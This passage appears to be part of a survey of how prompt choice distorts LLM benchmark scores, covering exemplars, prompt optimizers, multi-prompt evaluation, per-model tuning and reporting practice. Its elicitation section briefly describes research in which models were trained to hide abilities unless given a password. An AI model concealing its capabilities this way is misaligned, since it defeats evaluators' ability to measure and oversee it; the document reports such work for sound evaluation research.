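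*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method of extracting answers can affect a score. The team gave Qwen2.5-7B one exemplar from GSM8K's training questions and scored its solutions in two ways. The same solutions scored 3.0% with a rule that looked for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when the team instead asked the model to state its final answer as a number. With eight exemplars, the rule still found no valid answer in 16% of the outputs.

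The next table gives their GSM8K results. The exemplar columns show the best score among prompts with one to 16 exemplars, so those scores are slightly inflated. For the last column, each model wrote its own exemplars by solving training questions step by step, and the team kept the solutions that reached the right answer.

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Exemplars from GSM8K | Exemplars the model wrote |
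|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, lost almost 10 points with the dataset's exemplars. Bad extraction can't explain the drop, since fewer than 1% of its answers were invalid. Llama gained 13 points from the exemplars because, when it saw only the question, it often answered before reasoning. In Pushkin and colleagues' table, Qwen reaches 87.6% with the dataset's exemplars, only a point below its score with none, although they say the exemplars clearly hurt it and give its maximum with them as 83.4%.

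Mathstral did far better with exemplars in its own style than with the dataset's exemplars, and the other two models did somewhat better. This suggests the damage comes from making a model imitate someone else's way of writing solutions. If so, it is a form of model overfitting, in which exemplars suit models that need to be shown how to reason but hamper those that have already learned a better way.

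Exemplars without reasoning can also lower accuracy by stopping a model from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues placed five example questions with only their final answers before each GSM8K question. The share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The same exemplars raised accuracy by 2.9 points among forced answers, which involved no reasoning even without the exemplars.

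### Models trained to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced an open model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ariel and colleagues include the paper in a list of published claims about which models benefit from prompting. By their account, it says that few-shot prompts consistently made the model worse and recommends zero-shot prompts, but doesn't explain how it compared the two.

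The advice doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. Examples can show a model where the labellers drew the line between, say, four stars and five, which it couldn't work out by reasoning about a single review. A school arithmetic problem has no such unstated convention, apart from the answer format.

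Asking reasoning models to reason step by step also seems to add little. The second Wharton report, as Ariel and colleagues summarize it, found a negligible benefit for these models and a larger one for other models, especially older or smaller ones. Wording can still affect how long a reasoning model works on a problem. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a study of OpenAI's first reasoning model on medical questions, includes a prompt that elicits more reasoning. It tells the model that there is no rush and that the writer "will be very sad" if it answers quickly and gets the question wrong.

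Separating a prompt's effect from the model's default behavior is getting harder. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off. To get a direct answer from one of these models, an evaluator has to ask for one or write the start of the answer for the model, and the measured gain from a prompt depends on which method they choose.

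### Prompt optimizers on larger models

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, tested whether automatic prompt searches also help larger models less. One of the optimizers, EvoPrompt, combines and mutates prompts over several rounds and keeps the best. On SST-5, a benchmark for grading film reviews on a five-point scale, EvoPrompt improved accuracy by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 5.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version and 1.1% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

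These are relative gains. For DeepSeek-V3, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500, which could easily be luck. Two other optimizers each raised the model's score on this task by 0.4 points. Gains on the other three datasets, which involved sorting news, summarizing chats and simplifying sentences, were also mostly small for DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

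Size may not be the cause. DeepSeek-V3 also differs from the Qwen models in its training, and the optimized prompts were mostly light rewordings of the originals. People often disagree about the exact grade a review deserves, so the low scores on SST-5 don't necessarily mean that there was much room for improvement. None of the four tasks required several steps of reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

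Newer models can still improve when the starting prompt leaves out something that counts toward the score, as the GPT-5.4 research agent did with GEPA's prompts. How much room there is to improve on the starting prompt is therefore probably a better guide than model size to whether a prompt search is worth running.

### Scores too high to improve

Strong models now have almost no room to improve on GSM8K and MultiArith. The table compares the 2022 model for which Kojima and colleagues reported their gains with four later models. Dokme and colleagues tested the later models on 400 GSM8K questions and 300 MultiArith questions.

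| Model | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, step by step | MultiArith, plain | MultiArith, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| o3 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

GPT-5.4's half-point gain on GSM8K comes from two questions. It got only 12 wrong with the plain prompt, so a perfect prompt could add at most 3 points. On MultiArith, six models, from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to GPT-5.4, got 297 of the 300 questions right with both prompts. None of the eighteen models in the study did better on the original wording. Three of the questions may well be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, in which case 99% is effectively a perfect score.

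Strong models score so close to the maximum on these two benchmarks that comparisons can hardly ever show that a prompt helps. A prompt that greatly improves a model's reasoning will score about the same as one that does nothing. A prompt tuned on one strong model will also appear to transfer perfectly to another, because nearly every sensible prompt scores 97% or more on both models. Harm is still easy to detect, since scores have plenty of room to fall.

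The same problem may have affected parts of the 2024 replication. Vaugrante and colleagues describe accuracy on the cognitive reflection tests as near-perfect and recommend harder questions as models improve. Forcing models to answer directly also restores some room for improvement, as Qwen4-Max's 6-point gain on GSM8K shows, but it measures the value of written reasoning, not whether one prompt elicits better reasoning than another. Comparing prompts in that way requires problems that strong models still get wrong after reasoning, like the chess puzzles in the transfer study.

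## Evaluating models with many prompts or with prompts tuned to each

Prompt overfitting also distorts comparisons between models. A model's score can fall short of the best it could get with any prompt, by an amount that depends on the prompt used. If a prompt suits one model better than another, the gap between their scores reflects this difference in fit as well as any difference in ability. The invented scores below show how this can reverse a ranking.

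| Prompt (invented scores) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 62% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | 58% | 70% |
| Average | 66% | 73% |

Suppose the best model A can score is 84% and the best model B can score is 76%. With prompt 1, A leads by 8 points. With prompt 2, A scores 62%, which is 22 points below its best, while B scores 74%, only 2 points below its best, so B leads by 12. If A's developer wrote prompt 1 while testing it on A, and a leaderboard then used that prompt for both models, A would rank first even if it lost to B with every other prompt.

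Evaluators can use one fixed prompt for every model, report each model's scores over many prompts, or tune a prompt for each model. A fixed prompt takes little work and is easy to repeat, and it can also be defended on principle. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the designers of Holistic Evaluation of Language Models chose simple prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations". That is a fair test for people who will write plain prompts themselves, but it doesn't show whether rewording the prompt would change the ranking.

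Letting each contributor choose a prompt can be worse. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the ranking.

### Scores over many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued in *State of What Art?* that models should be evaluated with many prompts. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty rewordings by hand. This left 175 wordings per task for BIG-Bench Hard and about 240 per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. They then tested up to sixteen open models, from 2023 or earlier, on a sample of questions with each wording.

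They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-Bench Hard. In one extreme case, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one wording and ninth with another. Agreement may have been higher on BIG-Bench Hard because the team added an example of the expected output to those prompts, which showed the models the answer format.

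Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. Someone building a single application can pick the best wording, so they should compare models by their maximum score, MaxP. A company presenting a new model should report the average, AvgP. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score that penalizes a large gap between the two:

$$\text{CPS} = \text{MaxP} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP})\bigr)$$

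In the invented example, model A has a higher MaxP, but model B has a higher AvgP and a higher combined score (0.74 to 0.69). Real gaps between the maximum and the average can be much larger. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a maximum of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15.

MaxP, a model's score with its best wording, tends to be too high because it selects the highest of many noisy scores (the winner's curse). If 175 wordings were equally good and any two gave different results on 10% to 20% of 100 questions, the highest score would be 6 to 9 points too high. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen wording on a new sample of questions. AvgP, the average across wordings, avoids this problem but depends on which wordings are included. Many awkward phrasings will lower the scores of models that need clear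 instructions, even if no real user writes that way.

### Estimating the distribution from a few answers

Running every question with hundreds of wordings is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) offer a cheaper method, PromptEval, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. Picture a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each question, where every cell is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. PromptEval fills in a small part of the table and estimates the rest:

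1. The program picks which cells to fill, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts.
2. The model answers only those prompt-question pairs, and the program marks the answers.
3. The program gives each prompt $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, choosing the values that best fit the marks under the formula
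$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$
4. For each prompt, it adds the right answers it observed to the probabilities it predicts for the empty cells, and divides by the total number of questions.
5. It sorts the estimated scores and reads off the median and other quantiles.

For example, with a strength of 1.0 and a difficulty of 0.4, the formula gives a 65% chance of a right answer. Suppose a prompt got 14 right out of the 20 questions tried, and the predictions for the other 80 average 65%. The estimated score is (14 + 52) / 100, or 66%. This is lower than the raw 70% because the 20 questions happened to be easier than the rest.

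The basic version treats prompts as unrelated. Better versions estimate a prompt's strength partly from its features, such as its punctuation or a vector that represents its meaning, so results for one prompt inform the estimates for similar ones. Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate quantiles for 100 templates on MMLU using only as many answers as two ordinary runs. For a subject with 250 questions, that means about 500 answers, or five per template, instead of 25,000. The median is easy to estimate with so few answers, but the extremes need more.

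They interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5% quantile as what a user with no prompting experience might get. The 5% quantile also provides a worst-case measure, which Mizrahi and colleagues' set of measures lacks. But the 95% quantile only describes the hundred prompts in the pool. An expert would read the model's errors and write new prompts, which might be better than any of them.

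The formula also assumes that a stronger prompt improves the odds on every question, but Sadrieh found that a template often helps on some questions and hurts on others. This shouldn't bias a prompt's average much if the sampled questions are representative, but it makes an estimate from five answers noisier. PromptEval is therefore better at describing the distribution of scores across prompts than at predicting how a given prompt will do on a given question.

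Maia Polo and colleagues' full MMLU data, from 15 open models and 100 templates, also provide some evidence in favour of fixed prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first overall with every template. Within individual subjects, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points, but much of that could be luck. If 100 templates were equally good and any two disagreed on 10% of questions, the best and worst would differ by chance by 7 points on 250 questions, but by only 1 point on MMLU's 14,000. A single prompt may be enough to identify the best model on a large benchmark with a clear leader.

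### A prompt tuned for each model

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), a team from SAP and Stanford, argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that a company choosing a model should tune a prompt for each candidate, because it will use the chosen model with a tuned prompt. They tested five anonymous models from 2024 on GSM8K, OpenbookQA, five subjects from MMLU and five of SAP's own tasks, such as extracting data from delivery notes. The optimizer TextGrad revised only the instructions, while MIPRO, which ran on the three public benchmarks, also chose exemplars.

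They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after tuning. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. It averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets with TextGrad and 0.36 over the three with MIPRO. Five models make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.23 means about six of the ten stayed in the same order. The table gives the GSM8K results with TextGrad.

| Model | Shared prompt | Prompt tuned for the model |
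|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| B (closed) | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| C (closed) | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| D (open, 8 billion parameters) | 81.3% | 93.0% |
| E (open, 123 billion parameters) | 81.3% | 88.7% |

The smallest open model went from a tie for third to first. But the test had only 300 questions, and before tuning, all five models had scored within 13 questions of each other. A different sample of questions could easily have changed their ranking without any tuning, so the low tau exaggerates the effect of the prompts.

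Model D's gain of 35 questions is too large to be luck, but some of it came from answer extraction. In the example that Sadjoli and colleagues print, D was given the shared prompt and correctly concluded that Tom has 91 trees left "after 10 years". The script took the last number, 10, and marked the answer wrong. The tuned prompt told D to highlight its final answer at the end. Model A's rise from 66.4% to 96.8% on OpenbookQA may have a similar cause, since adding untuned exemplars to the original prompt had already raised its score to 97.4%.

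This matters less to a company choosing a model than to a researcher measuring arithmetic, because a product may well need answers that a program can read. On the delivery notes, model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1% once a new prompt stopped it from returning empty fields. A buyer who saw only the first score would have ruled it out, but model D was the best on that task both before and after tuning. The evidence on SAP's database-query task is weaker, because the test used all 56 available examples, including those used for tuning.

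In a larger study with named models, Aali and colleagues compared the standard prompt from Holistic Evaluation of Language Models with four alternatives, on six models and seven benchmarks. Choosing the best prompt for each model changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini remained first overall, but its average lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from about 6 points to 3.

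Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. The average score was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 66.2% with a zero-shot step-by-step prompt and 66.3% with the optimizers. A single prompt that lets every model reason may therefore remove most of the unfairness with very little extra work. Running something like the headroom test first would show whether tuning is likely to raise scores further.

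Some of the ranking changes are also uncertain. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini's initial lead over Claude was 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. GPT-4o's move on GSM8K from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 6 ahead is much clearer. But Aali and colleagues capped outputs at under 200 tokens, fewer than many models need for a step-by-step GSM8K answer, so the order may partly reflect which model writes more briefly.

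Prompt tuning can still change the ranking of models from 2026. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 before tuning and above both afterward, although its final lead over Muse Spark was only about seven puzzles.

### Search effort and overfitting

Tuning prompts for each model can favor the developer who tries the most prompts. In the invented example, A's best score is 84% and B's is 76%. If B's developer tried another 500 prompts and found one that scored 88%, B would move into first place even though the model hadn't changed, and some of the 12-point gain might be luck.

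Equal search budgets and held-out questions address both problems. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang et al.) turns this into a formal protocol for estimating how well a search would do on new questions. The evaluator stops the search, freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate set of questions, then randomly splits these questions in half ten times. Each time, the evaluator weights the prompts by their scores on one half and measures their weighted average score on the other. The final estimate is the average of the ten results, and randomly reweighting the questions gives its uncertainty.

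They tested the protocol on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro with eleven open models, two kinds of search, and budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. The winning prompt's own score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. With random search on the mathematics questions, that score agreed with the reference in only 21 of 44 cases on whether tuning beat the default prompt, while the protocol agreed in 42.

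Only part of that excess is luck. The protocol's weights are nearly equal, so a prompt that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which a well-chosen prompt should beat. Another method in the same experiments picked the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Its results averaged only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score, and that gap is a better estimate of the inflation.

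Equal budgets don't make a comparison completely fair. If the budget is in tokens, a model that writes long answers gets to try fewer prompts. A test that uses only one optimizer may also favour the models that optimizer suits. Liu and colleagues found that the second-best of their six optimizers changed from model to model, and that each of these ranked fourth or lower on some other model.

Testing on held-out questions from the same dataset also can't rule out benchmark overfitting. Across five tasks, Liu and colleagues' tuned prompts raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 on the others. A ranking based on tuned prompts is therefore useful to someone with that particular task but is weak evidence about which model is better in general.

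### Choosing a measure for the question

The three approaches answer different questions, so they can rank the same models differently without any of them being wrong.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How well will the model do for people who write ordinary prompts? | the average or median over many realistic prompts |
| How badly might it do for someone with no experience of prompting? | a low quantile, such as 5% |
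| Which model should a company use for one fixed task? | each model's tuned prompt, with equal budgets and held-out questions from that task |
| Can the model do something dangerous? | the best result from a thorough search, checked on held-out questions |

For the last question, a low average across prompts is not reassuring, because an attacker who can try hundreds of prompts needs only one that works. Evaluators therefore try to draw out as much of a model's ability as they can, which they call *elicitation*. It includes prompting, giving the model tools, letting it make several attempts and sometimes training it further.

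*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, aims to test advanced models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Its researchers follow a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and trying every prompt technique that might help. The checklist also covers data leakage and differences between the training and test questions, and researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but says that current methods are often "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

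If prompts transfer poorly, reusing an old model's prompts on a new one can make the new model look safer than it is. Shi and colleagues found a shortfall when they moved DeepSeek-V3's prompts to GPT-4.1. A similar shortfall on a test of dangerous skills could hide an ability that crosses a safety threshold. Overfitting causes the opposite error, because a prompt that contains hints about the test questions will overstate what the model could do for an attacker with a new target.

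To address this second problem, early guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recommended doing elicitation on a separate development set and not correcting a model's real failures during the final test. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Even a thorough search over prompts gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide certain abilities unless given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Few-shot prompting worked fairly well, but further training worked best. Failing to find a working prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the evaluator tried only a few prompts.

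### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can't judge these evaluations unless the evaluator describes the prompt and how they chose it. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the original reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose their evaluation instructions. One reason to withhold them is to keep test material out of future training data, but outsiders then can't repeat the comparison.

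Official guidance is still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide until March 2026 and said consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

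The evidence on prompt overfitting suggests that a report should state at least the following:

- The full text of every prompt, including system messages and exemplars, and which models received it. If the prompt is secret, the report should say so and give scores with a public one as well.
- Who or what wrote the prompt, on which model, and with which questions. Readers especially need to know whether any of the scored questions influenced the choice.
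- How many prompts the evaluator tried for each model, with which optimizer and at what cost. Aali and colleagues warn that unreported search budgets could encourage people to game leaderboards.
- Each model's score with a plain prompt next to its tuned score, with the number of questions and the margin of error for both.
- For an average over many prompts, where the prompts came from, how many there were and how widely the scores varied.
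- The output limit, the reasoning setting and the rule for extracting answers, with the share of answers that were cut off or unreadable.
- The prompt given to any language model that judged the answers. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 differently worded prompts, the ranking of the four models it was judging changed with 36% of them.

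## Methods for writing prompts that carry over

Retuning a prompt for every new dataset and model takes time and labelled questions, so several teams have looked for ways to produce prompts that keep more of their gain when reused elsewhere. The gains they report depend heavily on the baseline, and a plain step-by-step prompt is sometimes a stronger baseline than the optimizer a team chose for comparison.

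### Exemplars that the model writes itself

An early attempt to do without handwritten exemplars was Auto-CoT, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, built as follows:

1. A program turns each question in the dataset into a vector and groups similar questions into clusters, usually eight.
2. The model solves the question nearest the centre of each cluster, prompted with "Let's think step by step".
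3. The program keeps the question and solution as an exemplar if the question has at most 60 tokens and the solution at most five steps. Otherwise it tries the next-nearest question.
4. The exemplars from all the clusters go in front of every question in that dataset.

Nobody checks the solutions, so some of the exemplars may be wrong. Clustering reduces the effect of these errors. The team first gave the model the exemplars most similar to each question, which scored 82.8% on MultiArith, compared with 86.2% for random exemplars. The model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, so similar exemplars can share a mistake that the model then copies. In one example in the paper, the question asks how long a chef needs to cook the remaining potatoes. Both of the similar exemplars shown give the time for the whole batch, and the model does the same.

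With text-davinci-002, Auto-CoT matched or beat the handwritten exemplars on all ten datasets tested, but by an average of only 1.1 points. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, Auto-CoT scored 3.4 points higher than the handwritten exemplars on GSM8K and 3.6 points lower on MultiArith.

Auto-CoT generates exemplars automatically, but they are still fitted to the dataset. The method needs questions from the target dataset, and Zhang and colleagues took them from the test set. They also built new exemplars for each dataset, whereas the original eight handwritten exemplars were used for five of the six arithmetic datasets. If anything, the automatic exemplars are more closely fitted than the handwritten ones, and the team did not test whether they transfer between datasets.

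The method does have two advantages. It uses no labels, so it can't select exemplars that scored well by chance. And anyone who changes models can easily have the new one write its own exemplars. Pushkin and colleagues later found that models did better with exemplars in their own style, which suggests this is worth doing, although the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

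### A penalty for long prompts and narrow rules

Prompt optimizers that learn from errors tend to keep adding text. In TextGrad, a widely used one, a language model reads the wrong answers, criticizes the prompt and rewrites it. Each round can add a rule for the latest error, and the model seldom removes old rules.

Fu and colleagues, whose rule about tomatoes appeared earlier, measured this growth and proposed a remedy called TextReg. They tuned prompts on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that involve three objects. One task is to work out the objects' order from clues, and the other is to track them through a series of swaps. They then tested the prompts on seven-object versions of the tasks.

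| Rounds of tuning | TextGrad prompt | TextGrad accuracy | TextReg prompt | TextReg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 tokens | 42.0% | 41 tokens | 42.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 43.0% | 135 | 47.5% |
| 6 | 264 | 42.3% | 139 | 48.6% |
| 12 | 351 | 39.8% | 160 | 47.0% |

After twelve rounds, the TextGrad prompt was more than eight times as long as the starting prompt and scored 2 points lower. Length doesn't fully explain poor scores, because REVOLVE, an optimizer that also tracks how the model's answers change between rounds, produced a final prompt of 131 tokens that reached only 43.9%.

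TextReg is meant to discourage prompts that are both long and full of narrow rules. Fu and colleagues define the inefficiency of a prompt $p$ as

$$I(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \times \bigl(1 - \bar s(p)\bigr)$$

where $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is its length in tokens and $\bar s(p)$ is the average scope of its rules, from 0 for a rule that applies to almost no question to 1 for a rule that applies to all of them. A 160-token prompt with an average scope of 0.75 would have an inefficiency of 40, and a 350-token prompt with a scope of 0.5 would have 175. The aim is to minimize the training error plus $\lambda I(p)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

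The program never computes this sum, because it has no way to measure scope. The formula is a guide to the design, and unlike a PAC-Bayes penalty it guarantees nothing about new questions. In practice, each round has three stages:

1. A language model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for a single case and changes of style, and discards all but the general rules. It looks at whether a correction depends on details of the three questions in the current batch. It also consults a list of rules accepted earlier, and treats a rule that keeps coming up as more likely to be general.
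2. The program compares the current prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, the program asks for compression. If a language model judges that the rules have become narrower, the program asks for broader ones.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt. It must make the accepted corrections, but among the ways of wording them it should prefer those that satisfy the requests from stage 2.

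A correction can therefore still lengthen the prompt if the task requires it.

For the main test, the team tuned prompts on 36 training questions, with Qwen2.5-7B answering and GPT-4o doing the criticism and rewriting. They then ran the tuned prompts on four other small models. The next table shows the published scores averaged over those four. The SVAMP and MultiArith scores are for prompts tuned on GSM8K. In the "equal calls" column, TextGrad writes eight rewrites per round and picks one, so that it makes about as many calls to GPT-4o as TextReg.

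| Test | Fixed step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, equal calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| SVAMP | 87.4% | 84.5% | – | 87.0% |
| MultiArith | 95.6% | 93.3% | – | 95.7% |

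TextReg beats TextGrad on every row, and on tracking it also beats the fixed prompt by about 12 points. But on the two arithmetic datasets it does no better than an untuned step-by-step prompt. Its lead over TextGrad on the first four rows averages 7 points, but shrinks by about two thirds when TextGrad gets the same number of calls.

The TextReg paper reports headline gains of 11.8% over TextGrad and 16.5% over REVOLVE. These are percentage points, and each is the largest gain for any single model and test. Both come from Phi-3.5 Mini on the ordering task, where TextGrad and REVOLVE did badly. In the same two tests, TextReg beat the fixed prompt by 0.9 and 4.7 points.

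A much simpler precaution, accepting only rewrites that don't lower validation accuracy, worked nearly as well on arithmetic. While tuning on GSM8K, the team had let every optimizer accept a rewrite that lowered validation accuracy by up to 1%. Under the stricter rule, each optimizer accepted at most three of its twelve rewrites. TextGrad's average rose from 84.5% to 86.8% on SVAMP and from 93.3% to 96.4% on MultiArith, within a point of TextReg under the same rule. Most of the lost accuracy on these two datasets therefore came from accepting rewrites that slightly lowered validation accuracy.

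The main test changes the task and the model together, so it doesn't separate the effects of benchmark overfitting and model overfitting. A smaller experiment helps to do so. On seven-object tracking, Llama-3-8B scored 38.0% with TextGrad prompts tuned on Qwen and 47.6% with TextGrad prompts tuned on Llama itself. With TextReg prompts, it scored 48.3% and 50.8%, respectively. TextReg's lead shrank from 10 points to 3 when both methods tuned their prompts on Llama, which suggests that much of its advantage here came from resistance to model overfitting. On Phi-3.5 Mini, however, TextGrad prompts tuned on Qwen scored slightly higher than those tuned on Phi itself.

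The penalty can slightly lower scores on the tasks used to optimize the prompt. On held-out questions from the two three-object tasks, TextReg averaged about 2 points less than TextGrad, but it scored no lower on GSM8K.

### One system prompt for many tasks

TextReg tunes on one task and is designed to keep the result general. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) instead tunes one system message on 42 benchmarks at once, so that a rule useful for only one of them would add little to the message's score.

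They started with 300 instructions from earlier research, such as personas, emotional phrases and requests to reason step by step, and had GPT-4o expand them to 9,000. SPRIG combines these into system prompts and improves them over 25 rounds:

1. A small model, trained to predict which prompts score well, ranks the current prompts, and the program discards the lower half.
2. The program edits the best of the rest by adding, deleting, merging, reordering or rephrasing sentences, or by combining two prompts.
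3. It draws 100 of the resulting prompts at random and scores them on all 42 benchmarks.
4. The ranking model trains on the new scores before the next round.

The team did this separately for three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. On held-out questions from the same 42 benchmarks, the single system prompt improved the average score by about 10% over a blank one. It did significantly better than "Let's think step by step" and slightly worse than ProTeGi, an optimizer that wrote a separate prompt for every task. Combining the system prompt with ProTeGi's task prompts worked best. The winning system prompts typically contained two or three instructions about reasoning and as many about how to approach a question, such as rephrasing it first. Roles like "you are an AI assistant" were kept less often than expected by chance.

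Those results come from the benchmarks used for tuning. To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues ran the same English system prompts on five multilingual benchmarks that the search had not used. The prompts produced significant gains on four of them, while ProTeGi prompts tuned directly on these benchmarks produced no significant gain on any.

This is among the better evidence that a tuned prompt can carry over to other datasets, because it compares the transferred prompt with one tuned on the target dataset. However, one of the five benchmarks is not entirely new, since it is a multilingual version of MMLU, which was among the 42 benchmarks used in the search. Leaving several English benchmarks out of the search and testing on them would show whether the prompts work on new kinds of task as well as in new languages.

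Transfer between models went less well. On another model of similar size, the system prompts kept some benefit but lost the larger gains. On models from the same families with 70 billion parameters or more, neither the system prompts nor the task prompts alone gave a significant improvement, and the two together added 1.6%. The results support only the last part of the paper's claim, in its abstract, that the prompts "generalize effectively across model families, parameter sizes, and languages".

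### Learning how two models' prompts differ

If a prompt must suit its model, another option is to convert it when the model changes. After measuring how badly prompts transfer, Wang and colleagues developed PromptBridge, which is designed to learn the conversion once and reuse it.

One method tunes two prompts for each of 54 sets of programming problems, one on the source model and one on the target model. GPT-5 then reads the pairs of prompts and summarizes how the target's versions differ from the source's. For a new task, GPT-5 receives the source prompt and this summary and writes a prompt for the target, without needing any questions from the new task.

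The main comparison uses five programming benchmarks and prompts from GPT-4o. These prompts were close to the defaults, so the comparison tests PromptBridge's ability to improve an ordinary prompt more than its ability to repair an overfitted one. In a useful control, GPT-5 rewrites the prompt for the named target without seeing any pairs. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

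| Target model | GPT-4o's prompt reused | GPT-5 rewrite without pairs | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 38.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 29.8% |

PromptBridge beat direct reuse on all six models, by 1 to 6 points. But on the four open models, a plain rewrite by GPT-5 achieved at least 40% of that gain, and on the smallest it did slightly better than PromptBridge. The learned summary helped most on o3, mainly because the plain rewrite did very badly on the CodeContests benchmark. PromptBridge had an advantage there, since 24 of its 54 sets of problems came from the training part of CodeContests.

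The best-known results are relative gains on two harder benchmarks. One of them, SWE-Bench Verified, has 500 tasks that involve changing real software. The model o3 solved 33.4% of them with a prompt tuned on o4-mini and 46.0% with the converted prompt. That gain of 12.6 points, or 63 tasks, is far too large to be luck. The paper reports it as 27.39%, which is 12.6 divided by the new score, but the formula printed in the same paper divides by the old score, which gives 37.7%. Llama-3.1-70B gained much less, going from 38 tasks to 44.

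On Terminal-Bench, o3's reported gain is 39.44%. With the default prompt, o3 solves about 36% of the 80 tasks, and it did no better with the directly transferred prompt. If Wang and colleagues used their printed formula this time, the gain is relative and amounts to at most about 14 percentage points, or 11 tasks. The 10.53% gain for o4-mini could be as little as two tasks, from 19 to 21.

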